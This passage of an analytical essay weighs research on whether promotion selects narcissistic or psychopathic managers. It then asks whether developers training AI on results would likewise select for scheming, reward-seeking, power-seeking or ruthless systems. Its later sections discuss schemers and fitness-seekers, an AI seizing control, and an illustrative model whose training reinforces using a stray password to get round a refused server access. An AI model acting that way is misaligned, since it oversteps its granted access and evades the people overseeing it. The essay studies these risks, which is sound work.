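| Psychopathy | −.10 | .07 | .53 |

The three traits together explained only about 1% of the differences in job performance. Someone reading performance reviews would therefore have almost no chance of identifying the narcissists, even though narcissists engage in considerably more misconduct than other people. This supports premise 3, that selectors often do not see the companion traits. To see them, a company would have to look at how people got their results and how they treated colleagues.

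The two figures for psychopathy in the last two columns are hard to reconcile. Bullying is only one kind of misconduct, and perhaps the kind that comes most naturally to people without empathy. Many of the samples that O'Boyle and colleagues used for psychopathy were made up of police officers, whose employers may already have turned away the worst applicants. Sui and colleagues had only five studies for psychopathy, and the results varied so much that the true average could be anywhere from .28 to .71. Much of the research on bullying also relies on people describing themselves, and those who admit to being callous may be more willing to admit to bullying. The true figure for misconduct in general probably lies between the two.

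O'Boyle and colleagues also found that narcissism was more strongly linked to poorer work among people with authority, such as managers and police officers, than among others. Psychopathy was less strongly linked to misconduct among people with authority, perhaps because psychopathic people in these positions have learned to control themselves or because their misconduct is less likely to come to light. O'Boyle and colleagues warn that a few additional studies could change either result.

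The evidence on whether Machiavellian people rise is thinner. Earlier research reviewed by O'Boyle and colleagues found that they do fairly well in their careers, especially in loosely organized workplaces, and less well in more structured ones. Despite their reputation, they are not especially good at office politics. Being willing to manipulate people does not make someone skilled at it, and colleagues they have deceived are likely to be more careful the next time.

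O'Boyle and colleagues base their account of all three traits on the idea that work depends on people returning favours and trusting others to do the same. Machiavellian people don't expect anyone to repay them, so they hold back. Narcissists think the rules of give and take apply only to lesser colleagues, and psychopathic people care little about whom they hurt. In each case, other people eventually stop cooperating.

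### Why aggression may not pay

If losing people's cooperation hurts unpleasant people enough, they should have no advantage in the long run. Anderson, Sharps and colleagues (2020), in *People with disagreeable personalities (selfish, combative, and manipulative)*, tested this by following people from university into their careers. They measured disagreeableness, a tendency to be quarrelsome, cold, callous and selfish, before the participants started their careers, because power itself can make people behave badly. About 14 years later, they asked how much influence the participants had at work, whether they could reward or punish subordinates, and how high they ranked in their organization.

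Disagreeableness had almost no relation to later power in either study. The figure, which can be read much like a correlation, was .045 in the first study (457 people) and .02 in the second (214 people). Extraversion predicted power at about .25 in both. Disagreeable people did no better in organizations with an aggressive culture, and men gained no more from being disagreeable than women did. Being moderately disagreeable gave no advantage either.

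For the second study, Anderson and colleagues also asked the participants and their coworkers how the participants behaved. Power correlated with intimidating people (.21), being generous and caring about others' welfare (.36), competence (.45) and building alliances with influential people (.49). Participants who had been disagreeable at university intimidated people more than others did, but were less generous. The researchers estimated that intimidation raised disagreeable people's power by .114 and lack of generosity lowered it by .156, so the two effects roughly cancelled out.

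A manager who shouts down objections may win this year's budget argument. But if she needs three other department heads to back her proposal next year, they may remember the shouting and vote against it. This trade-off is smaller for extraverts. In the study, they were somewhat more intimidating than other people, but also more generous, more competent and better at building alliances.

These results fit the research on narcissism better than they first appear to. Anderson and colleagues held extraversion constant when they measured the effect of disagreeableness, and narcissism also has no link with becoming a leader once extraversion is held constant. In the survey of psychopathic traits, holding leadership positions was associated with boldness but barely with coldheartedness. Across all three lines of research, people seem to rise because they are bold and outgoing. Callousness helps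 them little, and those who rise are callous mainly to the extent that callousness accompanies boldness.

The studies' participants had attended selective American universities and were about 38 on average when the studies ended, so few are likely to have been running large companies. Only about a third of the people reached for the first study took part, although their personalities were similar to those of the people who did not. The results are also too imprecise to rule out a small advantage, as the true figure could be as high as .14 in the first study and .15 in the second. Anderson told Medical Xpress (2020) that the findings do not directly settle whether disagreeable politicians do better in elections, though he expects they too would struggle to keep allies.

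Callous people reached powerful positions about as often as kind ones, so the findings also don't show that organizations keep disagreeable people out of power. This is disappointing, given how much harm a callous boss can do.

### What a small correlation does under strong selection

Iowa State's press release calls the link between psychopathy and leadership weak, but warns that the rate at which psychopathic people become managers can be "quite dramatic" if organizations do not screen for the trait. Both can be true because the effect of a correlation depends on how strongly organizations select.

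Suppose that selectors choose people on one trait, that a second trait correlates with it at r, and that both follow bell curves. If the people chosen average i standard deviations above the pool on the first trait, their average on the second rises by

shift = r × i

The number i is called the selection intensity. It depends only on the share of candidates chosen:

i = φ(z) / p

Here p is the share chosen, z is the score a candidate must beat to be chosen, and φ(z) is again the height of the bell curve at z. For the top 1%, z is 2.33 and the curve's height there is 0.0267. Dividing that by 0.01 gives an intensity of 2.67. For the top 20%, the intensity is 1.40.

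The correlation between narcissism and seeming like a leader is r = .16. If an organization takes the 1% of candidates who seem most like leaders, their average narcissism is 0.16 × 2.67, or 0.43, standard deviations above the pool's. About 5.6% of those chosen score more than two standard deviations above the pool's average, compared with 2.3% of the whole pool.

The average has moved by less than half a standard deviation, but the share of extreme narcissists has more than doubled. A bell curve falls steeply toward its edges, so a small shift in the average can cause a large proportional increase in the number of people above a high cutoff. With the raw correlation of .12 instead of .16, the share would be about 4.5%.

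Few people reach the top of a large company in one step. Suppose there are five rounds of promotion, each keeping the top 20%, and that the correlation between narcissism and promotion is .16 in each. If the other factors that decide promotion are unrelated from one round to the next, the share of extreme narcissists rises to about one in six. With a correlation of .09, the figure for people who have known each other for more than a week, it rises to about 8%.

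Five such rounds let through one person in 3,125. If an organization picked the top one in 3,125 in a single round, with a correlation of .16, the share would be only about 7.6%. In a single round, most winners get through because of things other than narcissism, such as a good day or a friendly interviewer. Over five independent rounds, those things vary and tend to even out, while a person's narcissism stays the same and helps her a little each time. Repeated testing with fresh luck selects well for skill, as in the simulations by Denrell and colleagues, but it selects equally well for any other lasting trait that raises the score.

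These calculations are only illustrations. They assume bell curves, and nobody has measured the correlation separately at each level of a company. Real rounds of promotion are also not independent, because later committees read the same records as earlier ones and often listen to the same people. An outgoing candidate who has charmed one committee will probably charm the next. This overlap would bring the result of several rounds closer to that of a single round.

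The correlation might even become negative at higher levels. Grijalva and colleagues cite research by the Center for Creative Leadership on why promising managers' careers fail. The reasons included bullying, arrogance, betraying people's trust and being too ambitious. If narcissists often fail in these ways, later rounds of selection will remove some of the people that earlier rounds favoured.

Even under the strongest assumptions, five in six people chosen are not extreme narcissists. When the top 1% are selected only once, more than 94% of those chosen are not. For people, the research supports the modest conclusion far better than the strong one.

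### How many chief executives are psychopaths?

Popular claims about psychopaths in business go much further. CBS News' *Where the psychopaths are* reported that as many as one in five corporate executives are psychopaths, about the same proportion as in prison, while the figure for people generally is one in a hundred. Other headlines used "CEOs" instead of "executives".

The figure came from Nathan Brooks, an Australian forensic psychologist who studied 261 people for his doctorate. CBS described them as senior executives, but The New Daily's *The office psychopath is more common than we thought* (2016) described them as corporate professionals in a study of supply-chain management. Brooks and his colleagues studied about 1,000 people in all, and the share with psychopathic traits ranged from 3% to 21%. The headlines applied the top of that range to a different group.

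Brooks and his supervisor, Katarina Fritzon, also published the claim in a 2016 journal article, which they later withdrew after an investigation at their university (Retraction Watch, 2018). Fritzon said she had inadvertently paraphrased somebody else's dissertation. The retraction was therefore about copied text and does not show that the one-in-five figure was wrong. The better reason to doubt the figure is that the people Brooks studied were not a sample of chief executives.

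Any such percentage also depends on the cutoff researchers choose. *When it's not safe to be me*, a study of how managers' psychopathy affects employees, treats psychopathy as a set of traits that everyone has to some degree and that meet the clinical definition only when they are extreme or occur together. If scores follow a bell curve, 1% of an ordinary group scores more than 2.33 standard deviations above average, and 20% scores more than 0.84 above it. A researcher who used the lower cutoff could therefore find elevated psychopathic traits in one in five members of an ordinary group.

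The psychologists Paul Babiak and Robert Hare, cited by O'Boyle and colleagues, made a more careful estimate and found that 3.5% of top executives scored very high on standard measures of psychopathy. The same arithmetic gives a rough check on these figures. Suppose that 1% of the population counts as psychopathic, that executives are the top one in a thousand people on whatever qualities get someone chosen, and that psychopathy correlates with those qualities at .13, as in the survey of leadership positions. About 2.8% of executives would then be psychopathic, which is not far from Babiak and Hare's figure. For one in five to be psychopathic, the correlation would have to be about .47, more than three times as large as in the survey.

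## People who want to be in charge

Candidates for a senior post have usually partly selected themselves before a committee compares them. Some people apply, or tell their boss they would accept the post, while others never consider it. This can change the mix of candidates the committee has to choose from.

Suppose that 6 of a company's 300 employees are extreme narcissists, and that half of them apply for a vacant post, compared with about one in eight of everyone else. Extreme narcissists would then make up 3 of the 40 applicants, or 7.5%, compared with 2% of all employees. If a committee chose among the applicants at random, it would have a 7.5% chance of picking an extreme narcissist. Good interviews might reduce that chance, but they cannot identify good candidates among the 260 people who did not apply.

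People with dark-triad traits may have their own reasons for seeking leadership. In three experiments with 141, 238 and 602 people, *Leadership and the dark triad of personality* found that people high in these traits reacted to doubts about their sense of self with hostility towards others, which increased their motivation to lead. But most research on promotion, including the study of executives' stock options, starts too late to show who puts themselves forward.

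### Volunteers against a lottery

Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues (2026), in *How Do You Identify a Good Manager?*, isolated the effect of self-selection by randomly varying how people became managers. They brought 555 people, most of them graduate students, to a laboratory at the University of Essex. Participants were told what a manager would do and that managers and workers would earn the same on average, then rated from 1 to 10 how much they wanted to be a manager. In 20 sessions, the third of participants who wanted the role most got it, while in the other 19 managers were chosen by lottery. Participants gave their ratings without knowing which rule applied.

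Each of the 186 managers led four different teams, each made up of the manager and two workers. A team had about eight minutes to solve numerical, spatial and analytical problems, and its score was the lowest of its three subject scores. The manager decided who worked on which subject and could move people at any time. Only the manager could see the team's score, but the screen did not show which subject was lowest, so the manager had to ask the workers. Managers often got absorbed in their own problems and forgot to ask.

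The researchers had already tested how well everyone solved such problems alone, so they could predict each team's score. They credited each manager with the average difference between the predicted and actual scores of the four teams. A manager one standard deviation better than average raised a team's score by 0.22 standard deviations.

Teams whose managers had wanted the role scored 0.13 standard deviations lower than teams whose managers were chosen by lottery. After the researchers allowed for other differences between the teams, the gap was about 0.10, enough to move an average team from the 50th percentile to the 46th. This is good reason to doubt that people who want to be managers are better at it, but only weak evidence that they are worse. If how managers were chosen made no difference, chance would still produce a gap of at least 0.13 about 9% of the time. The researchers also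 assigned the selection method by session but calculated the margin of error by team, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

The people who most wanted to manage tended to be extraverted, willing to take risks, and male. Extraversion also accounts for most of the link between narcissism and being seen as a leader, so self-selection and selection may both favour extraverts. Promotion tournaments favour risk-takers, and these results suggest that risk-takers are already overrepresented among the people who enter.

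The volunteers were also more overconfident. After the last round, managers rated their performance against that of their peers. Among managers who had performed equally well, those who had wanted the role rated themselves 0.41 standard deviations higher than those without a strong wish for it. This form of overconfidence is overrating oneself relative to others, whereas the overconfident managers in Goel and Thakor's tournament underestimate risk.

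The volunteers' overconfidence seemed to extend to their social skills. Weidmann and colleagues tested these by showing people photographs of eyes and asking which emotion each expressed. Among managers who had volunteered, those who described themselves as better with people did worse on the test (a correlation of −.37) and tended to be worse managers. Neither pattern was significant among managers chosen by lottery. However, the researchers measured self-rated social skills by combining answers about extraversion and political skill, and an extravert may enjoy company without claiming to read faces well.

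Managing in this experiment brought no extra pay on average and was over within about two hours. People who want to be managers for the salary or the title had little reason to volunteer, so the results are better evidence about wanting to be in charge than about ambition in general.

### Choosing managers for their decisions

Among the lottery managers, only fluid intelligence (a correlation of .22) and economic decision-making skill (.23) clearly predicted success. Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. The researchers measured economic decision-making skill with a game about allocating scarce resources. A good player, for example, assigns a worker who is best at every job to the one where her lead is largest. Gender, age, work experience and personality did not reliably predict success.

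Good managers were better at noticing wasted effort. When time ran out, 13% of teams had someone working on a subject that was already at least ten points ahead of the team's weakest subject, so that person's work could not raise the score. Managers one standard deviation above average allowed this about half as often as other managers. They also got more work out of people, even though the workers' fixed fee gave them no financial reason to try harder.

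Weidmann and colleagues then used the lottery managers to compare several ways of choosing managers, measuring how well the top third on each measure had managed. Managers chosen for decision-making skill were 0.7 standard deviations better than managers who had volunteered. They were also better than managers drawn by lot and those who had solved the most problems on their own, whom a company following the Peter Principle would choose.

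This comparison probably overstates how well the test selects managers. Each rule selected only about 30 people, and the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance. With a correlation of .23, the formula r × i predicts that the top third would be only about 0.25 standard deviations better than managers chosen at random. The rest of the 0.7 must come from the volunteers' poor performance, from luck, or from a nonlinear relationship. The test also resembles the task, since both involve deciding who should do what.

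A study of a large South American grocery chain provides a check on this. Weidmann and colleagues gave similar tests to 225 store managers and used changes in sales when managers moved between stores to estimate how good each manager was. A manager one standard deviation better than average raised a store's sales by an estimated 25%, or $4.1 million a year. That figure may be too high, because the researchers used the same sales records to decide which managers were good and to measure the effect of their arrival. If a manager arrived just before a few lucky months, they would seem better at the job, and their arrival would seem to have raised sales more.

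The test scores are independent of the sales records, so they give a fairer result. In an analysis of 94 managers, those who scored one standard deviation higher on decision-making performed 0.19 standard deviations better on average. Fluid intelligence, which had mattered in the laboratory, did not predict performance in the stores. Hiring from the top third on decision-making would raise sales by an estimated 4.6% based on the store data alone, or by 16% assuming gains as large as those in the laboratory. The store data cover only people who were already managers, which limits the lower estimate and means the grocery study cannot show whether people who want to manage do it badly.

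The researchers also looked up the laboratory managers' careers on LinkedIn and found usable records for 73 of them. These managers received an average of 0.25 promotions a year, and those who had managed one standard deviation better received 0.16 more. Employers apparently rewarded some of the skill measured in the laboratory, although the researchers counted some moves from a poorer country to a richer one as promotions even when the job was similar. Volunteers listed an average of 4.1 management skills on their profiles, and lottery managers listed 2.4. A recruiter who searched for such skills would therefore find more of the volunteers, even though they had managed no better.

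### The case for managers who want power

Older research holds that good managers do want power. For *Power Is the Great Motivator*, McClelland and Burnham (1976) studied managers from large American companies who attended management workshops.

One of their examples is a manager they call Ken Briggs. He had been a very successful salesman, and he knew that his job as a manager was to help others succeed. But he scored above the 90th percentile for wanting to achieve things himself and only around the 15th for wanting power. His subordinates said that he delegated little and criticised them without ever rewarding them, and he admitted that he had been miserable as a manager for years. He looks like a textbook case of the Peter Principle, though McClelland and Burnham blame his motives more than his abilities.

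Psychologists in this tradition think that people are often unaware of what motivates them, so they have people write short stories rather than simply asking about their motives. They score how often the stories involve particular themes, such as influencing others. They also score signs of self-control, which they call inhibition.

The two scores together separate personal from socialized power. In stories by people with a strong power motive and high inhibition, the heroes tend to use power on someone else's behalf, which McClelland and Burnham call socialized power. People with the same motive but little inhibition want personal power. In the researchers' earlier work, these people were more often rude, drank too much, tried to exploit others sexually and collected status symbols such as fancy cars. People who wanted socialized power drank less and won election to more offices.

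McClelland and Burnham surveyed more than 50 managers at one company and judged them by their subordinates' morale. Most scored above average on the power motive, and the better managers tended to score higher still. Whether a manager wanted power more than he wanted to be liked mattered most. In the sales division, 80% of the better managers wanted power more, compared with 10% of the poorer ones. McClelland and Burnham attribute this to managers who want to be liked making exceptions for individuals, which everyone else finds unfair. Managers who wanted personal power did somewhat better than those who wanted to be liked, but their teams often fell apart when they left, because people had been loyal to them and not to the company.

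The best evidence about promotion comes from studies that followed people for years. *The Social Scientific Study of Leadership* (House and Aditya, 1997) describes a 1982 study by McClelland and Boyatzis, which found that a strong power motive, combined with self-restraint and a weaker wish to be liked, predicted managers' success over 16 years at the telephone company AT&T. David Winter had found a similar pattern over eight years among new managers in non-technical posts in the US Navy. Because the researchers measured the motives first, the promotions could not have caused them.

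This research suggests that large organizations do promote people who want power, which supports part of premise 2. It gives less support to the more worrying part, because the people who rose also had self-restraint. It also doesn't establish whether they led well, since a promotion at AT&T shows only that a manager impressed his superiors, who may have liked power themselves.

The method has several weaknesses:

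- A few short stories are a small sample of anyone's imagination, and someone who has just come out of a budget fight may write about power that day.
- Researchers have defined restraint differently. McClelland and Burnham scored inhibition, while House and Aditya describe a concern for using power morally. A cold, careful schemer might have plenty of the first and none of the second.
- Winter also analysed the AT&T records in 1991, with different measures, and got similar results. But this was the same group of managers, so it does not count as an independent confirmation.
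- In the morale study, cause and effect could run the other way, since a manager whose team is thriving may find it natural to write about influencing people.
- Burnham ran a consulting firm when the 1976 article appeared, so he may have had a commercial interest in the idea that managers' motives can be measured and coached.

House and Aditya add that research on leaders' traits has mostly covered American men. They also note that the theory should work best in large, non-technical organizations, where managers have to act through other people, but a 1996 study by House and others found that it worked best for chief executives of small entrepreneurial firms.

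The two lines of research conflict less than they seem to. Weidmann and colleagues asked people directly whether they wanted a particular role, whereas McClelland and his colleagues inferred a general motive that people might not recognise in themselves. Ken Briggs took a management job despite having little wish for power, and someone who strongly wants power might turn down a dull job. The Essex experiment also didn't measure restraint, so its volunteers could have included people who wanted either kind of power. Its teams worked together for about 15 minutes, which is too short for people to develop the loyalty or resentment that a manager builds up over years. A company choosing among volunteers can learn little from their keenness, so it should find out what they want the power for.

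### Chosen or made

Even if powerful people behave worse than others, they may not have been worse when they were chosen. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, tried to rule out selection by appointing leaders at random. In their first study, 162 Swiss business students each divided money between themselves and either one or three followers, who had no say. Each leader could keep a default split, make it more equal, or take extra money, which always cost the followers more in total than the leader gained. Some leaders could also take much more, again at a greater cost to the followers than the leader's gain.

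About 39% of leaders with one follower and three options took extra money. Adding two more followers or a fourth option raised the share to about 60%, and adding both raised it to 78%.

Participants in the second study first said what a responsible leader should do. Only about 3% said that a leader should take the extra money. The leaders then made 15 decisions in three stages. Some kept one follower and three options throughout, while others, again chosen at random, received two more followers in the second stage and the fourth option in the third. Among leaders who had said that taking extra money was wrong, 47% of those with less power never took it in the last two stages, compared with 19% of those with more power.

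Bendahan and colleagues conclude that power corrupts, but their leaders may have faced more temptation. The estimated chance that a leader would take extra money in all five decisions of a stage rose from 20% to 25% when leaders went from one follower to three, and then to 39% when they got a fourth option. That option tripled what a leader could gain, and someone whose values have not changed may refuse 50 points but accept 150. The extra followers also made taking money look less harmful, since a loss of 60 points for one person became a loss of 20 points each for three. The researchers acknowledge this second problem, and note that officials who steal from taxpayers similarly spread the loss over many people.

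Leaders who scored higher on a test of honesty took less at the start, but gaining power affected them about as much as it affected other leaders. The effect of power was larger in leaders with high testosterone. Mead et al. (2018) suggest that narcissism could explain this link, with power making leaders with high testosterone feel more entitled. If they are right, a study that measures narcissism only in sitting executives might be measuring an effect of the job.

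Premise 2 is about traits that candidates already have. If power produces those traits, studies of people in office will make selection look more harmful than it is. The study that measured people's disagreeableness while they were at university avoids this problem.

To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to ask everyone whether they wanted power, assign it at random among both those who did and those who did not, and measure how people behaved before and afterwards. Suppose the shares who then took money at others' expense were as follows (the figures are invented).

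| | Without power | With power |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted power | 30% | 50% |
| Did not want power | 20% | 30% |

In ordinary life, most people with power wanted it, and most people without it did not. An observer who compared these two groups would see figures of 50% and 20%, a gap of 30 percentage points. Self-selection accounts for 10 of these points, since people who wanted power behaved worse even without it. Another 10 come from power's effect on people who never wanted it. The last 10 come from the larger effect that power has on people who wanted it.

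Neither experiment fills in the whole table. Weidmann and colleagues knew who wanted to be in charge, but they measured team performance, not whether managers abused their position. Bendahan and colleagues measured abuse but did not report who had wanted to lead. They could have filled in all four cells by asking the students whether they wanted to lead before appointing anyone. A company could fill in the top row by drawing lots among equally good finalists for a post and tracking both the winners and the losers. The bottom row would be harder to fill in, because people who do not want power would have to accept it.

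## Does the argument carry over to AI?

A company can draw lots among its finalists because they are separate people whose characters formed long before the contest. An AI developer makes its own candidate, can keep changing it until release, and can run thousands of tests on it. According to premises 4 and 5, the argument still applies despite these differences, because developers also select for initiative and results, and power-seeking in AI systems also goes with these qualities and is hard to see.

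### Hiring, evolution and ruthlessness

The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra makes the closest comparison with hiring in *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (Cold Takes, 2021). In her analogy, an eight-year-old inherits a company worth a trillion dollars and must hire an adult to run it. The child has no trusted adult to ask and can judge applicants only by an interview or work trial that the child designs. Some applicants are "saints", who want to do what is best for the child. Others are "sycophants", who want the child to say they have done well, or "schemers", who have their own plans for the money.

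In the interview *Accidentally teaching AI models to deceive us*, Cotra worries that all three types of AI system would produce the same output in training and behave differently only later. This supports the last part of premise 5, that unwelcome traits are hard to see, but it gives no reason to think the most driven applicants are more likely than others to be schemers. Cotra calls the analogy imperfect, and it fits best where the AI system understands much more than the people judging it.

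In 2023, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks made a claim closer to the rest of premise 5. *The Selfish Machine?*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, sets out his argument before answering it. He argues that natural selection occurs whenever individuals differ, the differences affect how many successors each one has, and successors resemble their predecessors. AI systems meet all three conditions, because they vary and companies copy and build on the successful ones. Competition pushes companies and governments to adopt whichever agents work best. Hendrycks expects those agents to be deceptive and power-seeking, with weak moral constraints, because an agent that will break a rule when nobody is looking has more ways to reach its target than one that never will.

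That is not quite a correlated response. In Hendrycks's argument, power-seeking itself produces the results, so selection favours it directly.

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Steven Byrnes (2026) makes a prediction about artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people, and not about the language models of early 2026. He sees only two ways an AI system could find actions effective enough to run an innovative company for years. It could imitate skilled people, or it could search for whatever actions bring about a desired outcome. He argues that the second method is ruthless unless someone finds a way to make it otherwise. For example, a rule against lying turns into a rule against getting caught lying, and a system with the goal of making someone happy might drug them by force.

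None of these writers relies on research about managers. Cotra offers a thought experiment, Hendrycks reasons from evolution, and Byrnes draws on experience with programs that plan towards a goal. Byrnes borrows the word "sociopath" from psychology but none of its findings. All three arguments are therefore equally strong whether or not the studies of narcissists, psychopaths and promotion are sound.

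### Developers reward finished work

Premise 4 is easier to establish than premise 5. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) describes a simplified version of how developers train a coding agent. The agent attempts a series of programming tasks and receives a reward for each attempt. The reward is the number of tests its program passes plus a score from a reward model, a second AI system that evaluates the work. The number of tests passed depends only on the finished program, not on how the agent wrote it.

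Training an AI agent on results favours initiative, even if the developer never mentions it and the score doesn't measure it directly. If nobody is there to answer questions, an agent that stops at the first obstacle to ask for help will pass fewer tests than one that finds a way round.

Commercial incentives also favor driven AI systems. Developers routinely publish the share of test tasks a new model completes, and a customer who buys an agent to save time has little use for one that needs constant help. Byrnes thinks that AI able to invent new sciences and build new industries would have a market worth a quadrillion dollars, and that companies will therefore keep working until they have it. Boudry and Friederich, who are much less worried than he is, also expect strong incentives to build systems that understand their own situation, because these will be more useful.

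However, developers also train for obedience. According to *The behavioral selection model*, practical work on AI safety now mostly aims at systems that follow the instructions given in each context. The ideal system is closer to Frese and Fay's secretary, who finds her employer a better travel deal, than to a manager with plans for the whole company.

Developers can also see many more results than boards do. In Goel and Thakor's tournament, bold managers win because the board sees one result from each candidate and promotes whoever has the best one. A developer can run the same task thousands of times and reward each way of working according to its average score. Luck then mostly cancels out, and taking risks no longer helps unless it raises the average.

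The advantage comes back if the developer trains the model on only the best of many attempts. A way of working with more variable results will then produce more than its share of the top ones, as the bold candidate did. Averages are also misleading about rare disasters. Suppose a shortcut saves time on every task but destroys a customer's records once in a million tasks. Ten thousand training attempts will probably include no such accident, so the shortcut will seem to have no downside.

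### The candidate changes during selection

A promotion committee that chooses the most leader-like 1% of candidates ends up with people who are somewhat more narcissistic than the rest. The committee changes who holds the job without making anyone more narcissistic.

In *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, Ringer argues that reinforcement learning is also selection. He compares it to asking a hundred dogs to sit, breeding the ones that do and killing the others, until after enough generations a dog sits on command. People often compare reinforcement learning to giving a dog a biscuit for sitting, but in Ringer's example no dog ever gets a biscuit. Similarly, the training process uses the reward to choose the model's internal numbers, and the model need not want the reward or even have any goal.

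The example of the hundred dogs is misleading in one respect, because training usually selects among different ways a single model might behave. It can continue until the model behaves in one of those ways almost all the time.

An example with made-up figures shows how much this matters. When a server refuses it access, a model looks for a permitted route in 95% of attempts and uses a stray password in the other 5%. The permitted route finishes the task 40% of the time and the password 80% of the time. Suppose that each round of training makes each way of working more common in proportion to how often it succeeds. After n rounds, the odds of the model using the password are

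odds = (5 / 95) × (0.80 / 0.40)ⁿ

The first fraction is the odds at the start, and the second is the password's advantage, which doubles the odds in every round. The model uses the password in about 10% of attempts after one round, 63% after five and 98% after ten. In the earlier calculation about candidates, the share who were power-seeking also started at 5%, but choosing the top tenth raised it only to about 12%. Training could therefore make the strong conclusion true where a single selection would support only the modest one.

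Real training is less regular than this formula, and it cannot strengthen behaviour that never occurs. If the model never tries the password, the odds start at zero and stay there. *The behavioral selection model* suggests that this is why many current models finish training without certain kinds of cheating that would have scored well. Early accidents can also have lasting effects. A model that tries a trick a few times under close supervision and scores badly may never find the subtler version that would have worked.

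A developer has much more influence over its candidate than a committee does, for better or worse. A committee has to accept whatever correlation exists among the applicants, while training can weaken that correlation or create a new one, depending on what the developer scores.

### One record, several motives

Even if training favours using the password, it remains unclear what sort of system would result. *The behavioral selection model* approaches this question in terms of cognitive patterns, which are computations inside an AI system that affect what the system does. For example, a cleaning robot might have a pattern that makes it reach for any rubbish in the middle of its view. A pattern has influence to the extent that the system would act differently without it.

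In this model, a motivation is a pattern that favours actions it predicts will lead to some outcome. It need not involve feelings or a lasting goal, and it can aim at something as modest as closing every open bracket in a program. The model's central claim is that a motivation gains influence if it causes behaviour that gets selected.

To apply the model, one draws a diagram of causes and effects. For the coding agent, good programs pass tests, passed tests raise the reward, and a higher reward gives the patterns behind the program more influence on the system that the developer eventually releases. One then picks a possible motivation, places its goal on the diagram, and asks whether a capable system pursuing that goal would also raise its reward. Three kinds of motivation would do this as well as possible:

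- Fitness-seekers pursue selection itself or something that leads directly to it, such as a high reward.
- Schemers pursue something that selection would make possible. A system that wanted the world to contain more paperclips in fifty years would have reason to score well now, so that it would be in use later and could act on that wish.
- Kludges are collections of narrower motivations that together earn top scores. One might be a wish to pass tests when programming, and another a wish to please the reader when writing.

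These three motivations would produce the same training record, much as Ruth and Martin got identical results for different reasons. The developer's intended motivation, such as doing what the user asks, would produce that record too if the scoring were perfect. If some tests are faulty, a system with the intended motivation scores slightly lower, because a system that wants to do the job properly will fail a test that demands a wrong answer, while one that wants a high reward will give that answer and pass.

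Of the three, only schemers have a general reason to want lasting power, because power would help with almost any long-term goal. Whether fitness-seekers want it depends on what they pursue and over how long. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) considers a system that wants a high reward for its current episode, meaning the stretch of work that earns a shared reward. If an episode is a single short task, the system probably won't have time to gain much power before the reward arrives. If it treats its whole working life as one episode, seizing control might be the surest way to a high reward.

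A system could have even narrower concerns. In standard reinforcement learning, training strengthens each action according to its return, which is the sum of the rewards that follow it:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is a number, usually a little below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. If the developer scored each action separately, a system that cared only about the return on its present action might have little reason to cooperate with its own later actions. Redwood Research thinks such a system would be less dangerous, because taking over the world in one action is close to impossible.

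A kludge can include power-seeking without a general desire for power. For example, training might teach a coding agent to gather resources in coding tasks because doing so raises its scores. If the agent gathered more than its task needed, it would count as power-seeking by Azarm and colleagues' measure, even though it might not do the same when booking a flight.

*The behavioral selection model* lists several considerations that bear on which of these motivations will appear, but they conflict and don't settle the question. A single goal that applies everywhere is simpler than a collection of habits, which favours fitness-seekers and schemers over kludges. A great many long-term goals would lead to scheming, which favours schemers. But a schemer has to work out each time why scoring well serves its long-term goal, and training may remove reasoning that never changes the result. What an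 AI learned from human text also matters, especially if training stops long before scores reach their maximum.

Nobody has good estimates of how much weight each of these deserves. Grijalva and colleagues could measure how closely narcissism goes with seeming like a leader, but the behavioural selection model supplies no comparable figure for power-seeking in AI systems. It explains how premise 5 could be true, and equally how a developer could select for initiative and get a system with no interest in power. The model may also stop being useful if AI systems come to design their successors in detail.

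### Traits learned from human text

Selecting ambitious people seems to increase unwelcome traits mostly because those traits accompany extraversion and boldness. People acquire these combinations through evolution, upbringing and experience. A language model has had none of these, and it need not be sociable to be persistent. If premise 5 is true of AI systems, it must be true for a different reason.

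One possible cause is the model's pretraining text. A model trained on thousands of stories about ruthless tycoons may have learned to associate drive with ruthlessness. If later training strengthens its drive, its ruthlessness might grow too, which would be a correlated response in the full sense.

But text records what people believe and enjoy writing about, which can differ from how they behave. Anderson and colleagues found almost no relation between being disagreeable and later gaining power, yet the ruthless boss is a familiar character in fiction. Ambition and callousness might therefore be more strongly linked in an AI system than in people. They could also be more weakly linked, because the same text describes many engineers and nurses who persist through obstacles without wanting to control anyone. Experiments on AI systems can measure this link directly, unlike studies of managers.

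Byrnes argues that imitation is a safeguard because the language models of early 2026 got nearly all their abilities by imitating people, and most people are not ruthless. He expects this protection to disappear as AI systems learn to go far beyond what people have written, because they would then have to choose actions based on their results.

A reader of Byrnes's essay objected that a model might keep human-like goals because it started from human text, even if reinforcement learning later made it much better at pursuing them. Byrnes replied with a thought experiment in which someone seals millions of language models in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years, hoping to find new sciences inside. He argued that the models would have to choose which new ideas to keep by whether they worked, and that over the centuries this would dilute whatever the models had learned from people.

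That is plausible for a process lasting centuries, but it doesn't establish how much dilution happens when one model is trained. *The behavioral selection model* also predicts that imitation will matter less as developers train harder on results. Both sources therefore imply that a finding about today's systems may not hold for systems trained with much more reinforcement learning.

### Breeding out the unwanted trait

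Boudry and Friederich's main reply to Hendrycks is that AI systems resemble domestic animals more than wild ones. Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. AI systems clearly meet that standard, because companies decide which ones to develop, approve and release. They meet it better than house cats, which barely qualify because most choose their own mates.

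Wild animals evolve to be selfish because selfishness helps them survive and breed. Many dog breeds have evolved the other way because breeders kept the gentle and obedient dogs and killed the ones that bit people. Both cases meet the three conditions for natural selection, but they differ in what does the selecting and which traits it favors. Boudry and Friederich conclude that fierce competition between AI companies need not produce selfish systems if customers, regulators and developers reward other traits.

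Boudry and Friederich caution that domesticated AI systems are not necessarily safe. People have also bred dogs to fight, and an army might develop AI systems to be as lethal as possible. A developer could also reward aggression and deceit by accident if it trained several systems against one another, so that one could gain only what another lost. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that copied themselves without human supervision and competed for resources would be very dangerous.

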